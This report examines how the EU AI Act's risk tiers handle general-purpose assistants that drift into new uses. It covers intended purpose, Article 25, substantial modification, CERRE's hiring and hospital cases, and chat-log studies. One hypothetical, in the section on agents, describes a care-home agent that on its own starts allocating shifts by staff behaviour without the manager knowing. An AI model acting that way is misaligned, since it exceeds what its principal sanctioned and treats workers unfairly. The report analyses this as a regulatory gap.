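# How rigid risk categories behave when AI systems drift between uses

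## What are risk tiers, and why do multipurpose AI systems strain them?

A risk tier is a category, in a law or a voluntary framework, that determines which duties apply to everything placed in it. Regulators of food, banks and chemicals have used tiers for decades, and several governments have begun applying them to artificial intelligence. The most developed attempt is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems mainly by their purpose. But many of the most widely used systems have no particular purpose. The same chat assistant writes code, plans holidays and reads contracts, and its users keep finding new uses after release, so the purpose that determines its tier can change.

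### Why regulators sort by risk

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers believed that too much regulation was holding industry back. Regulators also lacked the time and money to address every problem. Sorting by risk let them focus on areas where a failure would do the most damage and leave the rest largely alone. Drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry lists what any such scheme involves. Someone has to decide whom or what the risk threatens and how much of it is tolerable, then assess it, sort it into categories, and attach rules and resources to the categories. In European meat safety, for example, the risk is to the public, and it is measured by the presence of bacteria such as salmonella. An animal or carcass that shows signs of risk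 gets a further examination.

Risk tiers save work because lawmakers make one judgement in advance instead of many later. Once they decide that software for sorting job applicants is dangerous enough to need documentation and human oversight, officials don't have to decide again for each product. Firms know their duties before they build. The duties are also supposed to match the danger. *Recital 26* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, calls for rules whose type and content follow "the intensity and scope of the risks". But a judgement made in advance is based on the typical member of a category, so unusual members get the wrong duties, and the judgement becomes outdated over time.

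It is hard to tell when a system's classification has become outdated. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating it anywhere from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. There is no equivalent of testing a carcass for salmonella that would show an AI system has crossed from one tier into the next, so the tiers remain lawmakers' judgements about kinds of use.

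### The tiers of the AI Act

The top tier consists of banned practices. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

High-risk systems come next and carry the strictest duties short of a ban. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The provider has to run a risk-management process, meet quality criteria for training data, keep technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The deployer, the party that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

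*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, sets out two routes into this tier. The product route covers AI systems that are, or are safety components of, products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, if those laws already require an assessment by an outside body. Under an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software that only assists users, tunes performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

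The other route is a list of uses. *Annex III*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Nearly every entry begins with "AI systems intended to be used", so whether a system falls under the list depends largely on its intended use.

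An AI system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, a form of self-classification subject at most to later checks. It documents its reasons, registers the system and gives the documentation to authorities on request.

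The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, both later than the original Act set. Providers don't have to comply before those dates, so there is no enforcement record to study.

Below the high-risk tier are transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital omnibus on AI*. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark the output as artificial. Everything else is close to unregulated, and everything else is most of the market. Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, in *Risk levels*, gives spam filters, product suggestions, customer-service chatbots and computer games as examples of applications with few or no rules. (Even the number of tiers is open to argument. The Commission counts four, while Gasiola and colleagues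 count three, because they do not treat the transparency duties as a separate level of risk.)

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks, and a general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model that keeps that range. *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities. The strictest model duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A chat assistant and the model behind it therefore fall under different rules, and knowing how the law treats the model does not tell anyone which risk tier the assistant belongs in.

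### One assistant, three tasks

That requires knowing the assistant's intended purpose. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, defines this as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. In the Commission's checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, establishing the purpose comes before both routes and straight after establishing whether the software counts as AI. The idea comes from product-safety law, as CEELM points out in *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*. It fits awkwardly with products like ChatGPT, which, unlike a lift, people use for many purposes.

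Suppose a care home subscribes to a chat assistant. In the morning, the manager asks it for a week's menu, then pastes in forty job applications and asks for a summary of each. In the afternoon, a nurse asks it how much of a drug to give a resident who weighs 48 kilograms.

The menu belongs in the unregulated remainder, but the job applications are harder to classify. Annex III covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications", and the European Commission's page on *Employment* gives an automated tool for matching and ranking candidates as an example. A bare summary might qualify for the exemption as preparatory work, though not if it amounts to profiling the applicants. The argument for exemption gets much weaker if the manager's next message asks the same, unchanged software which five people to interview.

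Calculating a drug dose is not a use listed in Annex III. It could only become high-risk through the product route, as a medical device, and that also depends on the provider's claims. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, explains in *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) that European guidance on medical software depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, not on how it works. A dosing calculator sold to hospitals would very probably be a medical device, while an assistant sold for general use probably would not, although the nurse may get the same dose from either.

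These three tasks would be classified differently if each had its own product, but the assistant is one product with one classification. Treating the whole assistant as high-risk would apply duties that lawmakers designed for hiring to the menu, while treating it as unregulated would leave the forty applicants without the protection that Annex III was supposed to give them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lean towards the stricter answer. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose, and the system would be high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. If this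 interpretation stands, many general assistants would start out in the high-risk tier, and later movement between uses would matter less. But the tier would then include both hiring software and menu planners, so a system's tier would be a less reliable guide to how dangerous it is.

### Three ways a classification goes out of date

A classification that was right on the day of release can still become wrong later. It helps to distinguish the causes, because different people notice them and different parts of the law deal with them.

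Sometimes the system itself changes, as when the provider swaps in a new model or gives the assistant memory or access to a company's files. The provider knows first because it makes the change. The Act calls such a change a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in a high-risk system's first assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An assistant that nobody has classed as high-risk has had no such assessment, so the concept is of little use for it.

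Use drift is the movement of an AI system, after release, into uses other than those for which it was classified. One example is the care home that bought an assistant for menus and letters and now screens applicants with it. The provider may not know about the new use, even though the deployer does. A separate legal test decides when a new use amounts to a new purpose. Paz (2025), in the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, treats use drift as the basic weakness of tiers, because a system can go from low-risk to high-risk through changes in how people deploy it, with no technical change. This is surely possible, but Paz argues it from the general theory of complex systems, and we can't determine from that theory how often it happens. Usage data is needed to judge whether this kind of drift is common enough to undermine the tiers.

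Sometimes neither the system nor its use changes, but people learn more about its risks. An audit might find that the assistant's summaries consistently play down the experience of older applicants. The tier was wrong from the start because the risk was already there, but nobody could have known. The remedy in this case is to change the list. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can, subject to conditions, add or amend uses by a delegated act. This is a form of secondary law that the Parliament and the Council can block.

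In practice the causes combine. A better model gives better answers about drug doses, nurses start to rely on them, and no one studies the errors until then.

### Edges, delays and widening

Duties jump at the boundary between risk tiers. Economists call such a point a notch. A small change in a measured feature causes a jump in cost or payment there, which gives people a strong reason to care about small differences. Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers may manipulate the measurable features of their systems to stay out of the high-risk tier, a practice they call "risk hacking". Paz expects firms to split up or rebrand products for the same reason.

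The general term for this is boundary gaming, which means changing a thing, its description or its measurement to land in a preferred category without a matching change in risk. A provider that removes a candidate-ranking feature to stay out of Annex III has done roughly what lawmakers hoped for, whereas one that keeps the feature and renames it "sorted summaries" is gaming. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since in both cases a product near the boundary ends up in the less strictly regulated category.

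Reclassification lag is the time between evidence that a thing is in the wrong category and the date its new category takes effect. The end date usually appears in an official journal. The start date is much more open to dispute, because one study rarely settles a question of risk. A researcher who counts from the first warning will report a longer lag than one who counts from the expert consensus.

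Category creep is the gradual widening of a category to include milder or different cases. A category may widen because it was too narrow to begin with, so creep is not necessarily a mistake, although the phrase sounds like an accusation.

### Two older records

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so there is no evidence from the Act of how often any of this happens. Two older classification systems can provide some evidence, because both have decades of documented revisions and in both a great deal of money or legal duty depends on how something is classified.

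One is the classification of disease. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) grew out of a list of causes of death adopted in 1893. The World Health Organization has run it since 1948, and the eleventh revision took effect in 2022. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), first published by the American Psychiatric Association in 1952, sets out criteria for each psychiatric diagnosis. Doctors and hospital coders use these categories for treatment, statistics and billing. Since 1983 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has paid hospitals a fixed sum for each group of diagnoses, and many other countries have similar schemes. This made upcoding possible, which means recording a patient in a category that pays more than the patient's condition warrants.

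The other is the labelling of chemicals. The United Nations published the Globally Harmonised System (GHS) in 2003 so that a substance would carry the same warnings everywhere, and the EU adopted it in 2008 through the Regulation on Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP). The categories often have numerical cutoffs. A substance whose estimated lethal dose by mouth is 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight gets a skull and crossbones and the word "Danger", while one slightly above that figure gets an exclamation mark and "Warning". Suppliers mostly classify their own substances, much as AI providers will, but the authorities set a harmonised classification for some substances, which binds every supplier. Other laws then rely on these classifications. EU cosmetics law, for instance, bars most uses of substances in the highest categories of cancer hazard.

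Neither record fits AI exactly. Chemical labels are based on hazard, a substance's capacity to cause harm, whereas risk also depends on exposure. A drum of methanol therefore keeps its hazard class when it moves from a laboratory to a paint factory. Methanol also doesn't change the way updated software does, so when its classification changes, the cause is nearly always new knowledge or a new rule. The chemical record is therefore useful for understanding lag and gaming, but of little use for understanding use drift. Disease classification is closer to AI in one respect, because the coder applies the category afresh to each patient, but the category describes a single case rather than a product that millions of people use in different ways.

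## What does the law do when an AI system moves to a new use?

The AI Act assigns an AI system to a risk tier based on the purpose its provider has stated, so a new use does not by itself change the tier. The tier changes only if somebody changes that purpose or an authority decides that the provider misclassified the system. This works reasonably well for software built to do one job. With a general assistant, it is often unclear whether the purpose has changed, and therefore whether the vendor, the customer or nobody has to meet the high-risk duties.

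### Purpose and misuse

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the use the provider specifies and the context and conditions of that use. Article 3(13), in the European Commission's edition, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from this purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Suppose a vendor sells an assistant for correspondence and clearly and consistently tells customers not to use it for hiring. A manager who pastes in job applications anyway is misusing it under the Act, even if that was predictable.

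Misuse does not change a system's risk tier. In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission says that a system whose intended purpose includes none of the uses in Annex III "cannot be classified as high-risk" under that annex. The provider makes this assessment before the system goes on sale, and actual use does not affect it. The correspondence assistant therefore stays outside the high-risk tier even if half its customers use it to rank applicants, while a system sold for ranking applicants is high-risk even if no customer uses it that way.

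Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse as part of risk management, but only for high-risk systems. If an assistant is outside that tier, calling the manager's behaviour misuse triggers none of the high-risk duties. Data-protection and equality law still protect the applicants, as they did before the Act.

### When a customer becomes the provider

The Act does have a rule for customers who take a system somewhere new. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, gives three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties:

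- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", general-purpose systems included, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Only the rule on modified purpose covers systems whose new use takes them out of the lower risk tiers, because the rules on rebranding and substantial modification apply to systems that are already high-risk.

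Once the customer becomes the provider, the original vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it still has to help. Under the 2026 amendments, this means handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider targeted access for testing. The vendor owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that ignored this exclusion then has to assess the system without the vendor's help.

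A vendor that prohibited high-risk changes to its system might escape the duty to cooperate as the original provider and still owe much the same thing as a supplier. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points to a different paragraph of Article 25, which requires anyone supplying a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and access needed for compliance. That paragraph has no matching exception for vendors that prohibited such changes. CERRE also finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the vendor that it has changed the system's purpose, and a vendor that sells access over the internet to thousands of firms can hardly find out on its own.

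CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input for the series, though the views are those of the author, Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg. Schnurr often warns that strict interpretations would burden firms, and some of these members have an obvious interest in that argument. The paper's cases are still useful because anyone can check them against the text of the Act.

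### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), whether a high-risk system has been substantially modified depends on what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment.

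CERRE applies the test to the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Later, the retailer's HR department also uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion. It feeds the system performance reviews and attendance records, kinds of data the vendor never trained or tested it on, and adds a feature that evaluates video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

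Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the unchanged software for every job it advertises, retrain the model regularly on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cutoff through vendor-supplied settings. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview, and CERRE does not think the Act is clear about any of them.

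The concept of a substantial change comes from EU product-safety law. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. Software updates usually count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. This helps a little with routine retraining, but much still depends on the first assessment. A provider that describes its system broadly at the start can change it more before needing reassessment than one that describes it narrowly. CERRE reasonably treats the breadth of the description as a strategic choice for the provider.

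Under the same definition, a modification can also move a system out of the high-risk tier and end the duties, though CERRE does not pursue that case.

According to the European Commission's draft, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any event. Putting a system whose design is unchanged to a new use is not obviously a change in design, so much of the drift in older systems may never bring them under the Act unless the customer becomes the provider of a new system under Article 25.

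### Who decides what a general assistant is for?

All of this assumes someone can say what the system's purpose was before it changed. The European Commission knew early that this would be difficult for general-purpose systems. Its 2025 consultation on classification, which appears in AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*, included questions about how intended purpose applies to such systems.

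Under the draft guidelines, an assistant sold as fit for any purpose is high-risk unless the vendor consistently rules out high-risk uses. The European Commission would apply this above all to uses the system can perform and the vendor could reasonably foresee. It would look at contracts, usage policies and advertising as well as the manual, and any limit would have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of them.

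Few vendors of general assistants would pass this test today. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says many advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to Annex III, and that excluding such uses in their terms may not exempt them from the high-risk rules. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, concludes from the examples in the draft guidelines that the Commission means to apply those rules broadly (*Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, 2026).

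The Act can also be read to mean that a general assistant gets its purpose from its user. On this reading, a chat assistant has no high-risk purpose until somebody uses it for one. According to DLA Piper, that user may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

The wording of the Act gives this reading some support. It defines intended purpose as the use the provider has *specified*, and a provider that says only "ask it anything" has not specified recruitment. Article 25 also lists general-purpose systems among those that are not high-risk until someone modifies their purpose, so the legislators evidently expected some assistants to start outside the high-risk tier. This rule covers only systems that nobody has classified as high-risk, so it would apply to few assistants if most were high-risk from the first day.

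There is a practical argument for the Commission's reading. A care home cannot document how a language model was trained or test it properly for bias, but the vendor at least could. Without a rule like this, a vendor could sell an assistant to every HR department in Europe without specifically mentioning hiring, and leave its customers with duties they cannot meet. But the reading somewhat strains the concept of misuse. The same foreseeable use counts as misuse if the vendor has clearly ruled it out and as part of the intended purpose if the vendor has not, so the risk tier depends on how carefully the vendor wrote its documents.

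The Commission's reading seems the better policy on balance, but the user-based reading fits the word "specified" more naturally. Only the Court of Justice can settle which is right, and a case probably won't reach it for years.

A digital-rights group, as well as companies, criticized the draft guidance in the consultation. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe asked for clearer interpretations of key provisions and warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application.

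The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems were originally due on 2 February 2026, and the delay helped to speed the law that postponed the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the adoption date. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), and says it is preparing those on Article 25. As of early December 2026, neither the final classification guidelines nor the Article 25 guidelines appear to be out.

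### From summaries to a ranking tool

Suppose the care home belongs to a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. The HR department first uses it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates, and finally has someone build a tool on top of it to rank them. CERRE discusses all three uses, and the draft guidelines help classify them. The outcome depends heavily on how the vendor has described the assistant.

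| What the company does | If the vendor consistently rules out hiring and other high-risk uses | If the vendor presents the assistant as fit for anything |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses the assistant for all staff | Vendor is the provider. Not high-risk. | Vendor is the provider. High-risk under the draft guidelines. |
| Summarises CVs | Vendor is the provider. Probably not high-risk. | Vendor is the provider. High-risk. |
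| Compares candidates | Unclear. Either the company is misusing a system outside the tier, or it has become the provider of a high-risk one. | Vendor is the provider. High-risk. |
| Builds a ranking tool | Company is the provider of the tool. High-risk. | Company is very probably the provider of the tool. High-risk. |

The European Commission's draft exempts a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search, because this has no material effect on who gets the job. Once a system assesses how well a candidate's experience fits the job description, it falls within Annex III. A free-text summary of a CV lies somewhere between the two, and none of the draft's recruitment examples is quite like it. Any summary leaves things out, and one that reports a two-year gap in employment but omits an evening course influences the reader without scoring anyone.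 Most people would still call a plain summary preparatory, but that view is harder to defend if the prompt includes the job description.

Comparing candidates can count as evaluation, which the draft defines as any assessment of suitability, merit or potential, including qualitative judgements. It is enough for the assessment to appreciably influence the decision. A table showing who holds which nursing qualification might still pass as a presentation of facts, but an answer to "Which of these six would be best on the dementia ward?" would not. In the Commission's view, having a manager make the final choice has no effect on whether Annex III covers the system, because human involvement cannot change what a system is for. It can, however, be relevant to the exemption for preparatory work.

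Annex III lists this kind of use, but that alone does not make the assistant high-risk or the company its provider. If the vendor has ruled out hiring, Article 25 applies only if the company has "modified the intended purpose", and it is not obvious how typing a question does that. The purpose is set out in the vendor's documents, which have not changed. A written instruction from the HR director telling all recruiters to compare candidates this way looks much more like a new purpose than one manager's habit does. The Act does not specify where the line falls between the two.

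CERRE also leaves the question open, but warns against a low threshold, which could turn many deployers into providers. Its other example is a university where lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then grade the students' work by hand against those answers. Education is on the Annex III list, and the model answers clearly affect the grades, but it would be odd to treat the university as the provider of a high-risk AI system because a lecturer used an assistant to prepare an exam. With a high threshold, however, the forty applicants in the care home example get none of the Act's protections, even though the assistant may have determined which of them the manager took seriously.

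The ranking tool is the clearest case. In CERRE's version, the company's software sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 because it has given the assistant a new purpose, even though the assistant is technically the same. It must then handle risk management, write the documentation and carry out the conformity assessment. These duties apply even if the company doesn't sell the tool, because putting a system into service for its own use is enough.

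If the vendor's assistant was high-risk from the start, the rule on modified purpose does not apply, because it covers only systems that have not been classified as high-risk. The company would probably still be the provider of the tool, either because it has substantially modified the assistant or because it has developed its own AI system and put it into service under its own name. The law is less clear when the vendor should have classified the assistant as high-risk but did not. Read literally, "has not been classified as high-risk" covers that case too, so a careless vendor could argue that its customer is responsible.

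These rules create awkward incentives. A company that builds a proper tool, with one tested prompt for every applicant, takes on the full set of duties, while a company whose recruiters each improvise their own prompts in a chat window may have none. The improvised approach is probably less fair and certainly harder to audit.

### An agent that enters a high-risk use by itself

In the hiring example, somebody decided to use the assistant on job applicants. CERRE also considers a general assistant whose vendor adds agentic features, which let it plan, use other software and act with little supervision. If the assistant is connected to a company's information systems, it may do things that serve a high-risk purpose even though nobody deployed it for that.

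Suppose the care home's agent has access to the staff calendar and email, and the manager tells it to keep the night rota covered. After a few weeks it is offering shifts first to the people who usually say yes. Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, and the European Commission's draft gives the similar example of a system that withholds delivery slots from workers with lower acceptance rates. Annex III does not cover allocation by neutral criteria such as availability. The manager's instruction allowed either method, so the use became high-risk because of the method the agent arrived at, which the manager may not know.

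Article 25 does not deal with this well. It makes a party responsible for modifying the intended purpose, but here the vendor excluded staff management and the manager only wanted a full rota. Holding the manager responsible still seems fair here, because the manager deployed the agent specifically to allocate shifts. It seems much less fair when the instruction is "look after the administration", and buyers want agents largely because they can accept instructions like that.

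The draft guidelines only partly close the gap. The Commission would assess linked AI components, including agents, as one system, so that a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts. But this rule applies only if the linked actions together serve an "intended high-risk purpose", so it does not cover a high-risk use that no one intended. CERRE asks for further guidance on how to divide responsibility between the vendor and the organisation using the agent.

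### A chain of hospital systems

The test also handles a second case badly, in which no system is put to a new use. CERRE imagines a hospital with four AI systems from four vendors along its surgical pathway. Each is high-risk and has passed its own conformity assessment.

System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. System B advises on the dose of anaesthetic during the operation and suggests more caution for patients whom A has rated as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward for signs of deterioration and also relies on A's rating. High-risk patients get tight alarm thresholds, and low-risk patients get looser ones to spare nurses constant false alarms. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

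The vendor of System A then releases an update that recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes the system more accurate for the elderly. The vendor announced this kind of change in its first assessment, so the update is probably not a substantial modification.

But B and C now receive scores that mean something different from the ones their vendors tested them on. An 82-year-old who would have counted as high-risk last month might now be in a lower class, perhaps correctly, and so get looser alarm thresholds on the ward. C's vendor never checked whether those thresholds are still safe for such a patient. An improvement to System A can therefore make System C worse, even though nobody has changed C.

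No single vendor has done anything that requires a new assessment. All four systems are already in the high-risk tier, so the tier does not trigger one either. If the chain were treated as one system, it could be checked for substantial change, but it would need a provider, and the only obvious candidate is the hospital that connected the parts. The draft's rule on linked components concerns the uses in Annex III, so it does not clearly apply to medical devices, which are classed as high-risk by the product route. Vendors must monitor high-risk systems after sale, and C's vendor might eventually notice that its alarms were coming late, but some patients would already have been harmed by then.

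### Colorado and South Korea

Other legislators have put less weight on the vendor's description. Colorado's AI law, as signed in May 2024, applies to a system that "when deployed" makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan, housing or health care. It excludes general chat tools under certain conditions, but not when they make such a decision or are a substantial factor in it. Whether the law covered the comparison of candidates would therefore depend on how much influence the assistant had, whatever the vendor's terms said. Legislators have since postponed the law and debated replacing it, so the 2024 text is better treated as an example of a design than as current law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines "high-impact AI" as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights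 in listed fields, including health care, hiring and loan screening. Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services with it must check in advance whether their system is high-impact, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. Official confirmation would help a vendor unsure about its assistant, but the vendor has to ask for it before most of the uses exist.

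## How often are general-purpose systems put to uses their tier did not foresee?

The large studies of chat logs show that people regularly bring medical, financial and legal questions to general assistants, and that roughly one consumer conversation in thirteen involves a high-stakes task. But researchers sort conversations by topic or stakes, while the AI Act sorts systems by intended purpose. None of the studies converts between the two, so they don't give a percentage for unforeseen uses.

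Until the Act's high-risk rules apply, most assistants have no official tier to drift from, so strictly speaking there is no use drift to count. For now, the logs can show how wide the range of uses is and whether it is changing.

### What people ask about

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort a random sample of ChatGPT messages by topic, so that no human had to read them. Their main sample comes from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, by co-author Deming (2025), gives a finer breakdown. Tutoring and teaching account for 10.2% of messages and programming for 4.2%. None of the study's 24 topics corresponds to hiring, credit or law, and health shares a topic with fitness, beauty and self-care.

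OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare, or billions a week. One in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare in any given week. Health therefore accounts for a small share of messages even though many users ask about it, and a regulator could reasonably care more about the share of users.

A fixed list of topics can also hide uses. For a separate paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete chat histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They first sorted the conversations into the 24 topics, then used software to cluster them without a preset list. Health was the most common theme in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), and finance and ways of earning money online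 made up 10–17% of conversations. The participants came from a crowdsourcing platform where people do small jobs for pay, which may explain some of their interest in earning money online.

People also change how they use the same account. Work and non-work messages were about equal in number in June 2024, but a year later 73% of messages were non-work. Deming reports that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use happened within groups of users who had signed up at the same time, so most of it did not come from a new kind of customer. This is the closest the logs come to showing drift, but it does not suggest that people moved towards regulated uses in particular.

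The evidence conflicts on whether people are delegating more of their work to AI. In the four-country data, the share of conversations in which the user delegates a task rose from under 20% in early 2023 to 30–35% by late 2025. Deming found the opposite for ChatGPT as a whole, where requests to produce something fell relative to requests for information or advice in the year to July 2025. The two studies used different samples, periods and classifiers, and it is hard to say which better reflects a typical office.

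### High-stakes tasks

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the uses that risk tiers are for. The Stanford team studied 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, held between 25 April and 9 May 2026 and drawn from a random sample of consumer accounts. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the researchers only totals. A language model rated each task by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage an error could do.

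About a third of the conversations contained no task to rate. Of the rest, the model rated 44% as "consequential", for instance a delicate email to a client, and 12% as "high-stakes", such as a regulatory filing or a contract that creates legal liability. A separate screening question found a high-stakes task in 7.8% of all conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) says the study found consequential tasks in over half of conversations, but that is true only of conversations with a task. The consequential and high-stakes groups together make up about 37% of all conversations.

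Legal and financial guidance ranked highest, with about 24% of conversations in the high-stakes group. Personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked near the bottom, which shows how much this scale differs from a legal one. A question about a drug dose has no audience and produces no document, so the model could easily classify it as "no task". Releasing software to thousands of users counts as high-stakes, though the AI Act does not regulate most such software.

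The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. The team tested each question on ten public conversations. The model at first agreed with human labels 56% of the time, and the team reworded the questions until the model agreed on all ten. The test was small, and the team never checked the reworded questions against new human labels. Anthropic says that some questions that worked on the public data produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

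### The same topic, different purposes

Annex III does not cover an applicant asking an AI system how to improve their CV, but it may cover a recruiter asking the system to assess the applicant from that CV. A topic classifier run on the logs would probably put both conversations under employment.

Most of the published figures seem to describe use by applicants. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a million conversations in March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found that in about 38,000 of the remaining 639,000, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26% and personal finance 11%. The table gives these as shares of all 639,000 conversations and lists the available figures beside the uses that EU law regulates.

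| Field | What the logs show | What EU law treats as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Over 5% of ChatGPT messages (OpenAI); about 1.6% of Claude conversations seek personal health guidance (Anthropic) | Many medical devices for diagnosis or treatment; emergency triage |
| Employment | About 1.5% of Claude conversations seek career guidance (Anthropic) | Filtering and evaluating applicants; managing staff |
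| Education | 10.2% of ChatGPT messages are tutoring or teaching (Deming) | Admissions, grading, monitoring exams |
| Credit | About 0.6% of Claude conversations seek personal finance guidance (Anthropic) | Judging whether someone is creditworthy |
| Law | About 24% of Claude's legal and financial conversations are high-stakes (Shao and colleagues) | Helping courts research and apply the law |

Perhaps very few of the conversations in the middle column belong in the right-hand column. A person with credit-card debt is asking for help, while the law is concerned with the bank that decides whether to lend to them. Some conversations do come close to belonging in the right-hand column. Anthropic mentions questions about medication doses and immigration routes, some from people who said they could not afford a professional.

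These data largely omit the people who make decisions about others. The ChatGPT sample covers only consumer plans, and Anthropic confirms in an appendix that the Stanford study included no Team, Enterprise or API customers. If a care home's company buys business accounts, or builds a ranking tool on a model through its API, its forty applicants never appear in the logs. If a manager uses a personal account, the conversation would appear, but only as a conversation about CVs.

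Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers more kinds of traffic but gives no shares for health, hiring, credit or law. It sorts conversations by what Claude produces, such as explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), and a ranking of applicants could fall under several of these. It does show that the mix of uses can change within a week. Personal use of Claude's chat and office products rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when medical questions and investment advice replace business letters.

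Surveys could fill this gap, because managers know whether they asked about a supplier or an employee. The June report links a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, and Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude mostly for other things. This is weak evidence that people seldom use Claude to manage staff. A session spent comparing applicants might count as human-resources work instead, and the published survey results cover respondents' own jobs and expectations, not their decisions about other people. The survey also relies on self-report and excludes infrequent users, and only 12% of its respondents are women.

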